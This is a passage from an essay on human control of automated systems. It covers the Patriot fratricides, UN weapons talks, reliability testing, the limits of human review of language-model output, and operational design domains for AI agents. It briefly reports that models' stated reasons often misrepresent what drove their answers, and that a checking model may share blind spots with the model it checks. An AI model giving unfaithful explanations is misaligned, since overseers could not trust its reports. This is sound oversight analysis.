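American crews used the Patriot air-defence system in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the system for the US Army, describes its two operating modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode a person orders each launch, while in automatic mode the computer launches missiles unless the crew stops it.

On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), published by the British Ministry of Defence, found that the battery's computer had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Tornado's identification transponder, which should have marked it as friendly, was probably not working. The battery's crew had about a minute to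 decide whether to fire.

Most of the causes arose well before that minute. The criteria for recognising such a missile covered the many types found around the world, though they could have been narrowed to the threat from Iraq. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery could reach its headquarters only by radio relay through another battery nearby. The army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, they would probably have seen the aircraft change course and the computer reclassify it.

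A second battery was in automatic mode when it shot down an American Hornet on 2 April, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the original Directive 3000.09, reconstructs the episode in *Army of None* (2018). The computer displayed an incoming ballistic missile that didn't exist. An officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, but did not intend this as an order to fire. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired once the launchers were ready.

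The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the losses in *Patriot System Performance* (2005). The batteries had faced nine ballistic missile attacks, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. The board found that the system's procedures were largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. This reliance on automation would have suited a war with heavy missile attacks and few friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, with new software, displays and training to make that possible.

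By Article 36's standard, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado decided to fire but did not have meaningful control, because they lacked accurate information and had only about a minute to act. The Hornet case predates the directive but is a good test of it. The officer exercised judgement by deciding only to prepare, and the system's design turned that decision into a launch. A battery of this kind, defending a base against sudden attack, could be exempt from the directive's senior review, but the directive would still require realistic testing and a display the crew could understand.

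Tracking failed in both cases. The people in charge had reason to destroy missiles and spare their own pilots, but the computer responded to speed, direction and angle of descent. With so many friendly aircraft in the sky, those measurements were a poor way to tell aircraft from missiles. The same software would have tracked the same reasons much better in a war with many missiles, so the engineers could not guarantee tracking at the factory.

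Tracing is harder to assess. The people who wrote the classification criteria understood them but didn't know in which war the criteria would be used. Commanders could have known that the battery had no direct link to headquarters. The crew saw the symbol on the screen but had little means of knowing how unreliable it was. Many people had part of the necessary understanding, but it is doubtful that anyone had enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions are good for identifying these gaps, but they don't specify how much understanding is enough. The relevant reasons are also far easier to identify after an inquiry than before a launch.

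### Should the amount of control vary?

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), the lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini argue that the amount of human control needed depends on the weapon and its mission. They say this control should prevent a malfunction from becoming a disaster, ensure that someone is accountable, and ensure that a moral agent decides about life and death. A gun that shoots down incoming rockets at sea leaves no time for deliberation and puts few civilians at risk, whereas a drone that hunts vehicles in a town leaves more time and puts more civilians at risk.

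Amoroso and Tamburrini use a scale by the computer scientist Noel Sharkey that ranks weapons by how much control a person has. At the strictest level, a person deliberates about a specific target before starting the attack. At the next levels, the computer proposes targets and a person chooses or approves one. Weapons at the level below attack unless a person vetoes the attack within a limited time, and weapons at the lowest level attack with no human involvement. Amoroso and Tamburrini would apply the strictest levels by default and let states agree on exceptions, such as requiring only a human veto for purely defensive weapons that fire at objects. Uncertainty about a new weapon would then favour more control.

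This is more useful than one phrase for all weapons, because a commander or a tester could check a given weapon against it. But the Patriot cases show two problems. First, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado approved the launch, which is more involvement than a veto, but their approval did not help because their information was wrong. Second, a purely defensive battery may face a missile and a friendly aircraft within the same hour, so the right level of human involvement depends on what is in the sky as well as on the type of weapon.

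In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued that "meaningful human control" attracted wide support partly because nobody had settled its meaning, which allowed governments with conflicting policies to endorse it. If she is right, the phrase would lose some supporters if it were defined precisely.

The UN talks give her some support. The December 2025 draft uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the words preferred by the Americans and by the British group and leaves out "meaningful". In September 2026 Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control". According to a UN transcript, Türkiye's delegate referred to the final report's wording as "control and human judgment". Türkiye understands those words as neither creating a new legal standard nor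 requiring constant, direct control of a weapon in every phase of its use. Russia also called human control important, and wants each state to decide its form.

Vague terms are common in law, including "competent and careful human driver" in the new driving rules, but much depends on whether specific duties follow them. In the weapons talks, such duties have been added to and removed from the draft. In January, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected that the latest draft no longer required effects to be "predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible. A similar requirement was back in the draft by July. On 3 September the chair removed a paragraph on manufacturing and transferring unlawful autonomous weapons, according to the transcript of the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging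 Technologies* (2026). He did so because some delegations had refused "shall", which they said sounded like a treaty, and he thought "should" might weaken their existing duties.

### Where the talks stood at the end of 2026

The group adopted the report the next day. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said it includes a requirement of control and human judgement, measures for exercising them, safeguards over a weapon's whole life, and rules on responsibility. Austria welcomed the agreement but complained that a few delegations had forced deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute.

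The convention's review conference in Geneva declined on 21 November to order the treaty negotiations that supporters had hoped for, JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. The convention works by consensus among its 128 parties, and the United States and Russia were among the opponents. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work out an instrument, and states will decide only at the end whether it should be binding. The Swiss president of the conference defended this as a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

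In the same week, the United States announced an understanding with China. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television on 20 November that President Trump and President Xi had agreed at their meeting in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Bessent used the administration's term "SI", for superintelligence, and said it "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*).

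Both of these reports rest on what Bessent said on television. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that a week later neither side had explained how the agreement would work. In November 2024, by comparison, the White House published a sentence in which Xi and President Biden affirmed human control over one identifiable decision, whether to use nuclear weapons. The word "involved" could describe a general who chooses each target or one who approved the software last year, and Bessent's second remark does not specify which military actions are major.

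### Control before launch

Of the six conditions, weapons rules rely most on a fixed task, stated operating limits and a responsible party. The commander defines the task for each mission, within limits on target, area, time and number of attacks. A weapon can easily detect the time and area limits because it has a clock and a means of navigation. It may be unable to detect that civilians have entered the area, although that is often the change that matters most legally.

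Under the drafts, states and individuals remain accountable for their decisions and cannot transfer that accountability to a machine. States must operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command and investigate possible violations. The drafts separately address whether the people in that chain understand the weapon, through testing and training.

The overseer's ability to judge matters as much as it does in driving, but the judgement often comes before launch. Once a drone is in flight, the commander may have nothing left to decide. This can be sound. An officer planning a missile strike on a particular bridge, for example, has time to study the bridge, consult a lawyer and choose when to strike. Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* explains that when a person selects the target in advance, they can fulfil the legal duty to verify it before deployment.

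Sari (2026) argues that this doesn't work for a weapon that selects its own target. He divides the duty into gathering information, assessing its reliability, judging the target's legal status and identifying the actual object or person. The duty applies to the specific target the weapon will strike, but when the commander activates the drone, nobody knows which radar that will be. On this view, part of the duty remains after launch, and either a person or the machine has to perform it. Tight limits make that part smaller, but the effect of a time limit depends on the location, because a town can change more in five minutes than an empty coast might in two hours.

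These rules put less emphasis on time to act and a safe state, and weapons often lack both. The operator of a drone without a radio link has no time to act once it has launched. The drafts accept self-destruction or self-deactivation as substitutes, and Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon that cannot stay within its commander's intentions to end the engagement or request operator input. Ending the engagement suits a drone that has found no target, but switching off an air-defence battery under missile fire protects friendly aircraft while exposing the soldiers it was sent to defend.

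## Why a fixed task makes oversight possible

Engineers define a motorway driving system's task in advance, and a commander sets a drone's task before launch. People can therefore specify what would count as a failure, test for it, and tell the person in charge what to watch for. A general-purpose model has no such fixed task, which makes it harder to test and changes what a person reviewing its output has to do.

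### Testing against known answers

Suppose a bank builds a system to predict which loan applicants will repay. Its developers hold back some old applications during training, run the finished system on them, and compare its predictions with whether the borrowers repaid. Wang and colleagues identify three properties that regulators can expect of such an evaluation. It is targeted, because it measures the job the developers trained the system to do. It is well scoped, because the evaluators know what sort of input the system will receive and can cover the range of those inputs. It is reproducible, because a second team with the same applications and the same measure should get the same result.

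They argue that a model with no set task lacks these properties. Evaluators then measure broad abilities such as reasoning, typically with multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions that are often very unlike what people use the models for. Nobody can list the inputs in advance. Companies also adapt a model through further training or written instructions, and it can then behave very differently on what looks like the same job, so the developer's test results may not hold for the customer's product.

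Some newer benchmarks are closer to real work. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks that experienced professionals in 44 occupations based on their own jobs. Each task asks for a particular product, such as a spreadsheet or a legal brief, so the evaluation has a target again. But the 220 tasks that OpenAI published cover only 208 of the 1,470 tasks it counted in O*NET, a US government database of jobs. When the researchers cut the instructions to less than half their length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context. Grades are also hard to reproduce, since expert graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time. Evaluators can therefore recover some of what Wang and colleagues consider lost, but only one task at a time.

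### Three thousand trials without a failure

The simplest calculation in reliability testing also depends on a fixed task. If a system fails in a proportion p of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance of no failures in n cases is (1 − p)^n. Testers who have seen no failures in 3,000 trials can calculate the value of p at which that result would have only a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)^3000 = 0.05 gives a p just under 0.001, so they can state with 95% confidence that the system fails in less than about 0.1% of cases. As a shortcut, they can divide three by the number of trials.

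Nuclear engineers reason this way about protection software, which has to act when something goes wrong in a reactor. Assessors of the Sizewell B power station in England worked with a target of one failure in 10,000 demands. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), reaching 99% confidence in that figure takes between 10,000 and 100,000 test demands. The formula above gives about 46,000 demands without a failure. That is a lot of testing, but the software's job stays the same throughout.

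The calculation is valid only if the trials come from the conditions of use. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) gives the strict version, that each test case must be as likely to come up in testing as in real operation. Engineers call the set of possible demands, with their probabilities, an operational profile. The bank can estimate one from last year's loan applications. It has to watch for changes, because a recession may bring in different applicants, but it knows what an application is and can tell when the mix has shifted.

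The office assistant that sorts out supplier contracts has no single failure rate, because the rate depends on the mix of work it receives. Suppose it makes a serious mistake in 0.1% of short letters and 10% of long contracts. In an office that sends it 99 letters for every contract, it fails about 0.2% of the time (0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 10%). In an office that sends equal numbers of each, the same software fails about 5% of the time, some 25 times as often. If the developer ran all 3,000 trials on letters, the second office would learn almost nothing from them about how often the assistant would fail there.

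*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) therefore asks assessors to specify both the intended use and what counts as a failure. Describing the use as "anything a user may ask" does neither. A provider could assess 3,000 requests drawn at random from last month's logs and get a real average failure rate for that month's users as a whole. But that average would not describe any particular law firm or police force, and it would go out of date as soon as people found a new use for the product. Somebody would also have to decide whether each answer was a failure, which is harder for advice on a divorce, where sensible people may disagree, than for a loan, which is either repaid or not.

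The statistics can still apply to work done by a language model. In the case study in *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), every input to a team of AI agents is one substance. The assessors sort such inputs into groups of similar difficulty, count how often each group occurs in the usage log, and include their uncertainty about those frequencies in the final estimate. They can do this because the task is fixed. It is a separate question whether a narrow product built on a general-purpose model will keep to its task.

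Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, accept that organisations have always managed the uncertainty of task-specific AI tools through procedures. A reoffending score may be wrong, but it comes with an error rate, a known direction of error, and a literature on how it fails. They argue that nobody yet has the methods to find these things out for a general-purpose model in police work.

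### The argument about review

Relins and Birks, of the University of Leeds, write about policing. They criticise human-in-the-loop review more sharply than any other safeguard. Their argument has three premises.

Suppose a judge has to decide whether to release a defendant before trial, and a tool has the fixed task of calculating a risk score from the defendant's age, charges and criminal record. The judge doesn't have to check the calculation. The judge may have information that the score leaves out, such as that the defendant has just started treatment for addiction, and can use it to decide whether the score makes sense. The judge and the tool do different jobs, and the judge takes responsibility for the decision.

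According to the second premise, a general-purpose model takes over the analyst's job. Suppose a detective asks a model to summarize a 400-page file on a child who may be in danger. The model produces several pages of fluent prose like those the detective would otherwise have written. The detective has no separate contribution left to make and can only accept or correct the finished analysis.

The third premise is that a reviewer can find an error in such an analysis only by already knowing the right one or working it out independently. A detective who knows the file well doesn't need the summary, and any other detective has to read all 400 pages, which is the work the police force bought the software to avoid. Full oversight is therefore incompatible with the promised saving of labour. Relins and Birks call this kind of review "conceptually incoherent" for many of the tasks proposed for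 general-purpose models, though they don't extend the claim to every task.

### What judges add to a risk score

Courts have relied on the idea that a person can make up for what a tool lacks. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) recounts how the supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin accepted risk scores in sentencing, reasoning that judges keep their discretion. Researchers have since measured how judges use that discretion, and the results are poor.

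In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail decisions by judges who saw an algorithm's recommendation and could overrule it. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of them did no better than if they had overruled it at random. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the same research, estimates that pretrial misconduct was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than if the algorithm had chosen whom to release, at the same overall release rate. The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They made more use than the other judges of relevant facts it did not have, such as drug use, and were less affected by shocking cases involving other defendants.

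So some judges do what a reviewer does according to the argument, but most judges in this study did not. Discretion can also help in one way and harm in another within the same court system. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that judges in Virginia spared young people the longer sentences a risk tool would have produced, but sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score. In Kentucky, judges ignored recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants.

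Pretrial risk scores are only moderately accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, cite a review in which studies of six pretrial tools put their accuracy between 0.64 and 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing. Very few studies report whether about 10% of people given a 10% risk go on to reoffend. In the first randomised field trial, judges followed the tool's recommendations 70% of the time, and their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who decided without it.

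Relins and Birks concede that task-specific systems in criminal justice were not always safe, but they argue that such tools took data, money and specialists to build, so there were few enough for regulators and auditors to keep up with. A police officer can create a new use for a general-purpose model by typing a sentence.

The bail research also offers a better defence of their view than the claim that judges review scores well. Researchers could find out how badly most judges were doing because the task was fixed. The tool predicted a specific kind of misconduct, and court records later showed whether it had occurred. Measurement was still hard because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The researchers got around this partly by using the random assignment of cases to judges. When a tool instead summarises case files, no court record later shows which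 summary was right.

### Does the model do the analyst's own work?

The second premise holds for summaries and assessments but not for every use of these models. If the detective asks for a list of the telephone numbers in the file, the model does clerical work and the detective still does all the analysis.

Many organisations would also class summaries as clerical. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) reports that guidance from a New York advisory committee lets judges delegate drafting to AI but not judgement. That distinction is hard to apply to summaries, and Relins and Birks are right on this point. A model that leaves out a neighbour's statement has in effect treated it as unimportant, and in a child protection case that may be the most consequential judgement in the document.

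### When checking costs less than doing

The third premise is open to more objections, because checking a piece of work often takes much less time than producing it. Patwardhan and colleagues report that experts needed 404 minutes on average to do one of the published GDPval tasks, while graders spent 109 minutes assessing a model's version, about a quarter as long.

This contradicts the strict claim that a reviewer must redo the work, but it supports a weaker claim about how much time the model saves. GPT-5 produced its version about 90 times faster than an expert. That advantage fell to 1.12 times with a single attempt and 1.39 times with repeated attempts when the researchers added review time and assumed that the expert would redo the whole task whenever the model's version was not the better one. Better models need fewer repairs, but Lijo (2026) points out in *Counting the Bandages*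 that review time still limits the saving. If an expert spends 109 minutes reviewing each output, even a perfect and instantaneous model makes a 404-minute task at most 3.7 times faster. The calculation also assumes that reviewers miss nothing, but the graders were choosing the better of two or more products, which is easier than finding every mistake in one of them.

Checking can take even less effort when a machine does it. A programmer can run hundreds of tests on a new program within seconds, without reading the code. Relins and Birks answer this objection with a 2025 study by Rein, in which programs that passed their tests were often still unfit for use. Coding models have improved a lot since then, but part of the problem is that tests cover only what somebody thought to specify. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) adds that such tests may not suit the task or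 what the user knows. A person who cannot program may see that all the tests passed without knowing whether they were the right ones.

In mathematics, the check can be nearly complete. If a model writes its proof in a formal language, a proof-checking program can verify every step. A mathematician then only has to confirm that the formal statement means what it should, which takes skill but far less work than finding the proof. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026) agrees that overseeing work takes less effort than producing it where such a limited check exists, but argues that AI is most useful on tasks that have none, including unfamiliar problems and research-level argument, where the reviewer needs full competence. That is too pessimistic about mathematics that a model can write formally, though it fits most other research well.

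Other fields can borrow part of the method. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes a system for legal work that would use formal checking to guarantee results such as filing deadlines, and would mark the points that require judgement. A lawyer would still have to judge those points, but would not have to recalculate the deadlines.

A summary of a case file can also cite its sources. If it quotes a teacher's statement and gives the page, the detective can check the quotation in under a minute. But the citations don't help the detective find a statement that the summary leaves out. Williams distinguishes errors of commission, which a reader can see in the document and check against the record, from errors of omission, which a reader can find only by redoing the work. A New York judge has named one such omission, ignoring appeal court decisions that bind the local court, as a major problem with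 AI-generated filings.

Given this distinction, the third premise is only partly true. Relins and Birks are right that a reviewer needs a complete analysis of the file to notice a missing witness, but a reviewer can catch invented quotations and miscalculated dates without one.

Two shortcuts might help with omissions. The detective could ask the model why it included what it did, but Relins and Birks cite research in which models' stated reasons often did not reflect what had determined the answer. A second model could also search the file for anything the first one missed, and it may well find some omissions. But *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that the checker and the system it checks may fail in the same ways, so that the amount of checked work looks adequate while shared errors go undetected. Somebody has to read a number of files in full to learn how many omissions the second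 model misses.

### Checking a sample

A police force can estimate how often summaries have serious omissions without reading every file. It could pick 300 summaries at random, have experienced officers read the complete files, and count the serious omissions. If they found none, the rule of three would put the omission rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence.

Williams doubts that statistics apply to generated documents. In litigation, software searches a fixed set of documents for relevant ones, so lawyers can estimate what share of them it has found. A generated brief is a single piece of writing, and lawyers can't judge the next one by it. This is a good objection for a lawyer with one unusual brief, but it is weaker for an organisation that produces thousands of summaries of the same type, from the same type of file, for the same purpose.

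Lijo works out how many drafts a worker would have to audit before they could reasonably stop checking. In the example, finding a mistake when there is one takes five minutes on average and repairing it takes ten, while a missed mistake wastes ten hours. Checking is worthwhile as long as more than about 0.85% of drafts contain a mistake. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that, the worker needs to audit 352 drafts, all on the same kind of task, and find no mistakes.

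That last requirement also depends on a fixed task. The American Bar Association lets lawyers verify less when earlier testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on a tool. Williams imagines a lawyer who has often used a tool to summarise short documents and now has it draft arguments from a large set of long ones. Because the tool looks the same, the lawyer may not notice that its record on short summaries no longer applies.

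In an experiment by Lijo, a mistaken belief of this kind led reviewers to check less and miss errors, though the reviewers were AI models, so the results are not direct evidence about people. The reviewers checked financial briefs that each contained nine figures, and 30% of the drafts had one wrong figure. When Lijo told them the true error rate, they let no wrong figures through. When Lijo told them the rate was 3%, they looked up about seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained an error. They corrected the wrong figure whenever they looked up a line that exposed it.

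An organisation can spot-check its reviewers as well as its software. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) recommends planting errors for reviewers to catch, like the wrong letters that would test the office assistant's user. The testers must decide beforehand what counts as an error. This is easy for a false date but harder for an omission, because they must first agree that the missing fact mattered.

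From a good sample, a police force can learn that fewer than 1% of its summaries have a serious omission, but not which ones. It may reasonably accept that for routine burglary reports, but in the case of the child in the 400-page file, somebody may have to read the file.

### One file, four requests

How far the argument holds depends more on the request than on the model. The detective might make any of these requests about the same file:

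| Request | A sound way to check the answer | Must the reviewer redo the work? |
|---|---|---|
| List every telephone number | Search the text for number patterns | Hardly at all |
| Quote what each witness said about one evening | Open the cited pages | Only to find a missing witness |
| Summarise the file for a supervisor | Check the stated facts, then read the file for omissions | Largely |
| Assess whether the child is in danger | Form an independent view from the file | Yes |

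The argument is strongest for the assessment and nearly as strong for the summary. It applies to the quotations only in the search for a missing witness, and it fails for the telephone numbers. One option Williams gives lawyers is to divide a task and use the tool only for the parts they can verify. A police force could likewise allow the requests for telephone numbers and quotations but leave the summary and the assessment to its officers.

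It would then have to maintain the division in practice. Relins and Birks observe that a supervisor may rely on an incident summary, which may seem like an administrative convenience, to decide whether to escalate a concern about someone's safety. The detective also types all four requests into the same box in a general-purpose system.

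## Can operating limits be written for a general-purpose model?

Carmakers write operating limits for a driving feature when they describe its operational design domain (ODD). A police force begins to do the same for a model when it lets officers ask for telephone numbers but not for an assessment of a child's safety. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, by Heidy Khlaaf, proposes writing such limits for AI systems in general. The security company Trail of Bits published the paper in March 2023, and it came out again as a preprint in 2026.

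Khlaaf objects that most assessments cover a system's general properties without stating where people will use it. She considers such an assessment intractable for a general-purpose model because the model has so many applications, each with its own risks. Developers who set no operating limits have no list of conditions to test, and they can't tell when the model is being used outside the conditions they did test.

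Her version of the ODD has five categories. The right-hand column shows how she fills them in for one hazard, that a skin cancer classifier may miss cancers in some patients because its training data didn't properly represent all skin tones.

| Category | What the assessor records | Skin cancer classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The field in which people use the system | Human health |
| Users and agents | Who is involved, including the role of any human in the loop | End user |
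| Vector | The part of the system through which the harm arises | Training data |
| Protected characteristics | Groups that the harm may fall on | Race |
| Assets | What the organisation has to protect, such as data, money or equipment | Data |

Khlaaf rates this hazard as critical and probable. The developers would then choose a remedy, rate the hazard again, and repeat until no undesirable risk was left.

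Assessors are supposed to consider how the categories interact, which quickly becomes a lot of work. Khlaaf lists 17 sample fields of application, from journalism to defence, and nine roles for a human in the loop, such as correcting the system or answering for its decisions. Those two lists give 153 pairs. Adding her 19 protected characteristics gives 2,907 combinations, not counting vectors or assets.

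Khlaaf avoids most of this by requiring a separate assessment for each intended use. Once the field is fixed, 171 combinations of role and characteristic remain, and an assessor can probably dismiss many of them quickly. She models this approach on aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements. Nobody certifies a "generic" vehicle for every domain, and she thinks it is unproductive to assume evaluators must first test general-purpose models on every conceivable task.

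The comparison with aircraft works well for a finished product but less well for one with an open text box. An airliner's function stays the same after certification, whereas a pupil can use a homework helper for legal advice by asking it about a tenancy agreement.

Khlaaf's categories help people in a meeting think of hazards and state a system's limits, but detecting when the system leaves those limits is a separate problem. A car has to detect that it is leaving its ODD, whereas software usually can't detect a user's religion, or whether the employee reading its output is there to correct it or only to take the blame. Khlaaf also leaves the probability of each hazard to future research.

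### Smaller domains, and doubts about the written ones

Engineers can make detection easier by dividing a large domain into small ones. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a self-driving car with several simple backup systems, each built for one situation. In traffic, a forward-looking radar and emergency braking may be enough. On a motorway, the backup has to look further ahead, so it uses cameras and adjusts the speed. A detector recognises which situation, or "micro-ODD", the car is in and selects the matching backup. Bloomfield and Rushby think engineers might be able to build this detector without AI, because its task seems fairly simple.

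A shop could copy this design by building one small product for refunds and another for delivery questions. But something has to send each message to the right product, and a customer may report a broken parcel and ask to cancel a subscription in the same message. Sorting such messages generally takes a language model, so the detector is no longer a simple part that engineers can check by conventional means.

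Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish products with a specific function from general-purpose AI. Developers can foresee the hazards of a specific product from its function and surroundings. The product can also shield its model from some dangers. For example, a medical advice system does not need to query its model about how to make chemical weapons, and should be unable to. For a general-purpose model, they consider assurance impossible until the application and its hazards are known. They add that a general-purpose tool should perhaps meet a higher standard than any single application built on it because it faces more demands, even though it is harder to assess.

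Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, doubt that a written operational design domain (ODD) matches the real operating domain, even for a narrow system. If engineers build a pump to work between two temperatures, a thermometer can show when it is outside that range. A neural network works on arrays of numbers, and the conditions in which it fails may not fit any category people would think to list. For example, an image recogniser labelled street art on a building as a bus. An ODD that listed weather, lighting and road type would not have identified this risk.

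They argue that refining the written description may only create false confidence. They would rather probe the model to find where it works and design safeguards for the gaps, though they are unsure how feasible this is. Retraining could also move the gaps, and safety engineers would then have to revise the safeguards.

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center have since tried to derive the domain from data. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, report that the EU's aviation safety agency already extends the ODD to any AI-based system. But they consider it almost impossible for experts to write down beforehand how some conditions interact, for example where complex weather is involved. Their method starts from recorded conditions that belong in the domain. Each recorded point gives a new condition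 a score between 0 and 1, which falls with distance, and the software combines the scores a₁, a₂ and so on as

1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…

A condition that scores 0.5 from one recorded point and 0.4 from another gets a combined score of 1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.7. If the combined score reaches a set threshold, the condition counts as inside the domain.

Operating limits can be written for quantities such as altitude and speed, because software can calculate how far apart two values are. The distance between two meanings is harder to calculate. "Cancel the order" and "don't cancel the order" differ by one word but mean opposite things, while two requests with no words in common may mean the same thing. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) note in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that there is still no suitable measure of distance between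 meanings.

They nevertheless propose an ODD for agents built on language models. It covers the physical surroundings, what the sensors can perceive, and circumstances such as the time of day. It also adds rules about authorisation and social norms such as privacy. In their example, a caregiver sends a robot to three rooms, and the software blocks one visit because a clinical procedure has made that room off limits. Within the ODD, an "autonomy envelope" sets how independently the agent may act, which tools it may use, and how far it may go before a checkpoint.

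Bensalem and colleagues propose checking the agent's plan, the current conditions and the execution separately. If each check is right 99% of the time, all three are right at least 97% of the time (3 × 0.99 − 2), even if their failures are related. But someone has to measure those percentages first, and again whenever the developer updates the model.

Other proposals define what an evaluation covers. *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (2026) has experts declare an "operational envelope" for a chatbot in one field, such as answers about only one subject. A survey, *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025), suggests a tree of domains and tasks. An agent might be classified under household, then object manipulation, then indoor. Both proposals would make test results easier to compare, but neither would prevent a user from typing a request outside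 the tested scope.

### An agent that refunds orders

Suppose an online shop builds an agent on a general-purpose model. The agent may refund orders less than 90 days old, up to 200 euros, for customers who write in Italian. The shop also wants it to pass a case to an employee if the customer is in distress or the claim looks fraudulent.

| Limit | How software can check it | What the check leaves open |
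|---|---|---|
| At most 200 euros | Compare the amount with the cap before paying | Several smaller refunds on one order |
| Order under 90 days old | Subtract the order date from today's date | Whether the period should start at delivery |
| Refunds only | Give the agent no other payment tool | What the agent writes to the customer |
| Italian only | Run a language detector | Very short or mixed messages |
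| Customer not in distress | Search for warning signs in the text | Distress that the customer doesn't express |
| Claim not fraudulent | Compare the claim with delivery records | A false story that fits the records |

Software can check the amount, the date and the tool exactly. These checks run outside the model, so they work however badly the model misreads the message. If the shop also allows at most 50 refunds a day, it can lose no more than 10,000 euros a day in refunds, even if the agent approves every claim. The shop can calculate this limit without testing the model. But the figure leaves out customers whose valid claims the agent refuses, and promises the agent makes in writing.

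Distress and fraud can be harder to recognize. For example, a customer might explain in one unemotional sentence that her husband ordered the coat and has since died. The order is 95 days old, so the agent follows the rules and refuses the refund, although the shop would have wanted an employee to see the message.

The difficulty is both that the model can be wrong and that the shop can't easily measure how often. A car's rain sensor also makes mistakes, but engineers can measure how often by comparing it with a better instrument. The shop may discover a fraud weeks later, when a parcel comes back full of newspaper, or never. It will probably never find out how many distressed customers gave up.

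Part of the problem is that nobody has written such limits down. According to *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* (2026), a field's constraints do not naturally exist in a form that AI systems can access and apply consistently. For example, an experienced employee may be more generous after a delivery failure without having seen a rule about it.

The shop can use a measurable substitute, for example by sending every third claim from the same customer to an employee. This flags some honest customers who were unlucky and misses anyone who commits fraud only once. Driving rules similarly treat a blink as a sign that the driver is available. Such a substitute is acceptable if somebody checks how well it matches what it stands for.

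A narrow task also makes some errors easier to spot. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a car on a motorway that detects a bicycle, which is actually a picture painted on the back of a truck. Bicycles are not allowed on motorways, so a simple rule can override the mistake. Similarly, if nothing in the shop costs more than 150 euros, software can reject a refund of 180 euros without knowing why the agent proposed it.

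### The same exercise for an open assistant

Limits based on order date or refund amount do not apply to an assistant that answers any question, so its provider has to find others. The provider could specify the languages it has tested, the file types the assistant accepts and the maximum length of a request. Software can check all of these, but they have little to do with danger. A question like "How many tablets?" can be dangerous to answer even though it is short, in plain English and has no attachment.

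Limits on subject matter relate more closely to the danger, but it is much harder to detect when a request crosses them. Suppose the provider rules out medical advice. A pregnant woman asks for a week of dinner recipes, a carer asks for a translation of the leaflet from a packet of pills, and a novelist asks how a character would treat a burn. Each request is partly medical. Blocking all three would make the assistant much less useful, but allowing them all would leave the limit with little effect.

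Sometimes a request doesn't contain the information needed to judge it. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine someone who asks a model to rewrite a text. The user may be a non-native speaker improving their own work or a student disguising someone else's, and their requests could be identical. A better classifier would not help, because it would receive the same words. The provider could ask users their purpose, but the student has a reason to lie.

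Providers of open assistants mostly rely on lists of forbidden uses. A driving system's operational design domain (ODD) instead lists the permitted conditions and treats everything else as outside. A car whose ODD omits snow should therefore refuse to drive itself in snow, whereas an assistant remains available for any dangerous use its provider forgot to forbid. A list of prohibitions protects people only from hazards that somebody has already thought of, and for a general-purpose model Bloomfield and Rushby would have developers consider every function it might perform in every setting.

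### Limits on tools and on sequences of actions

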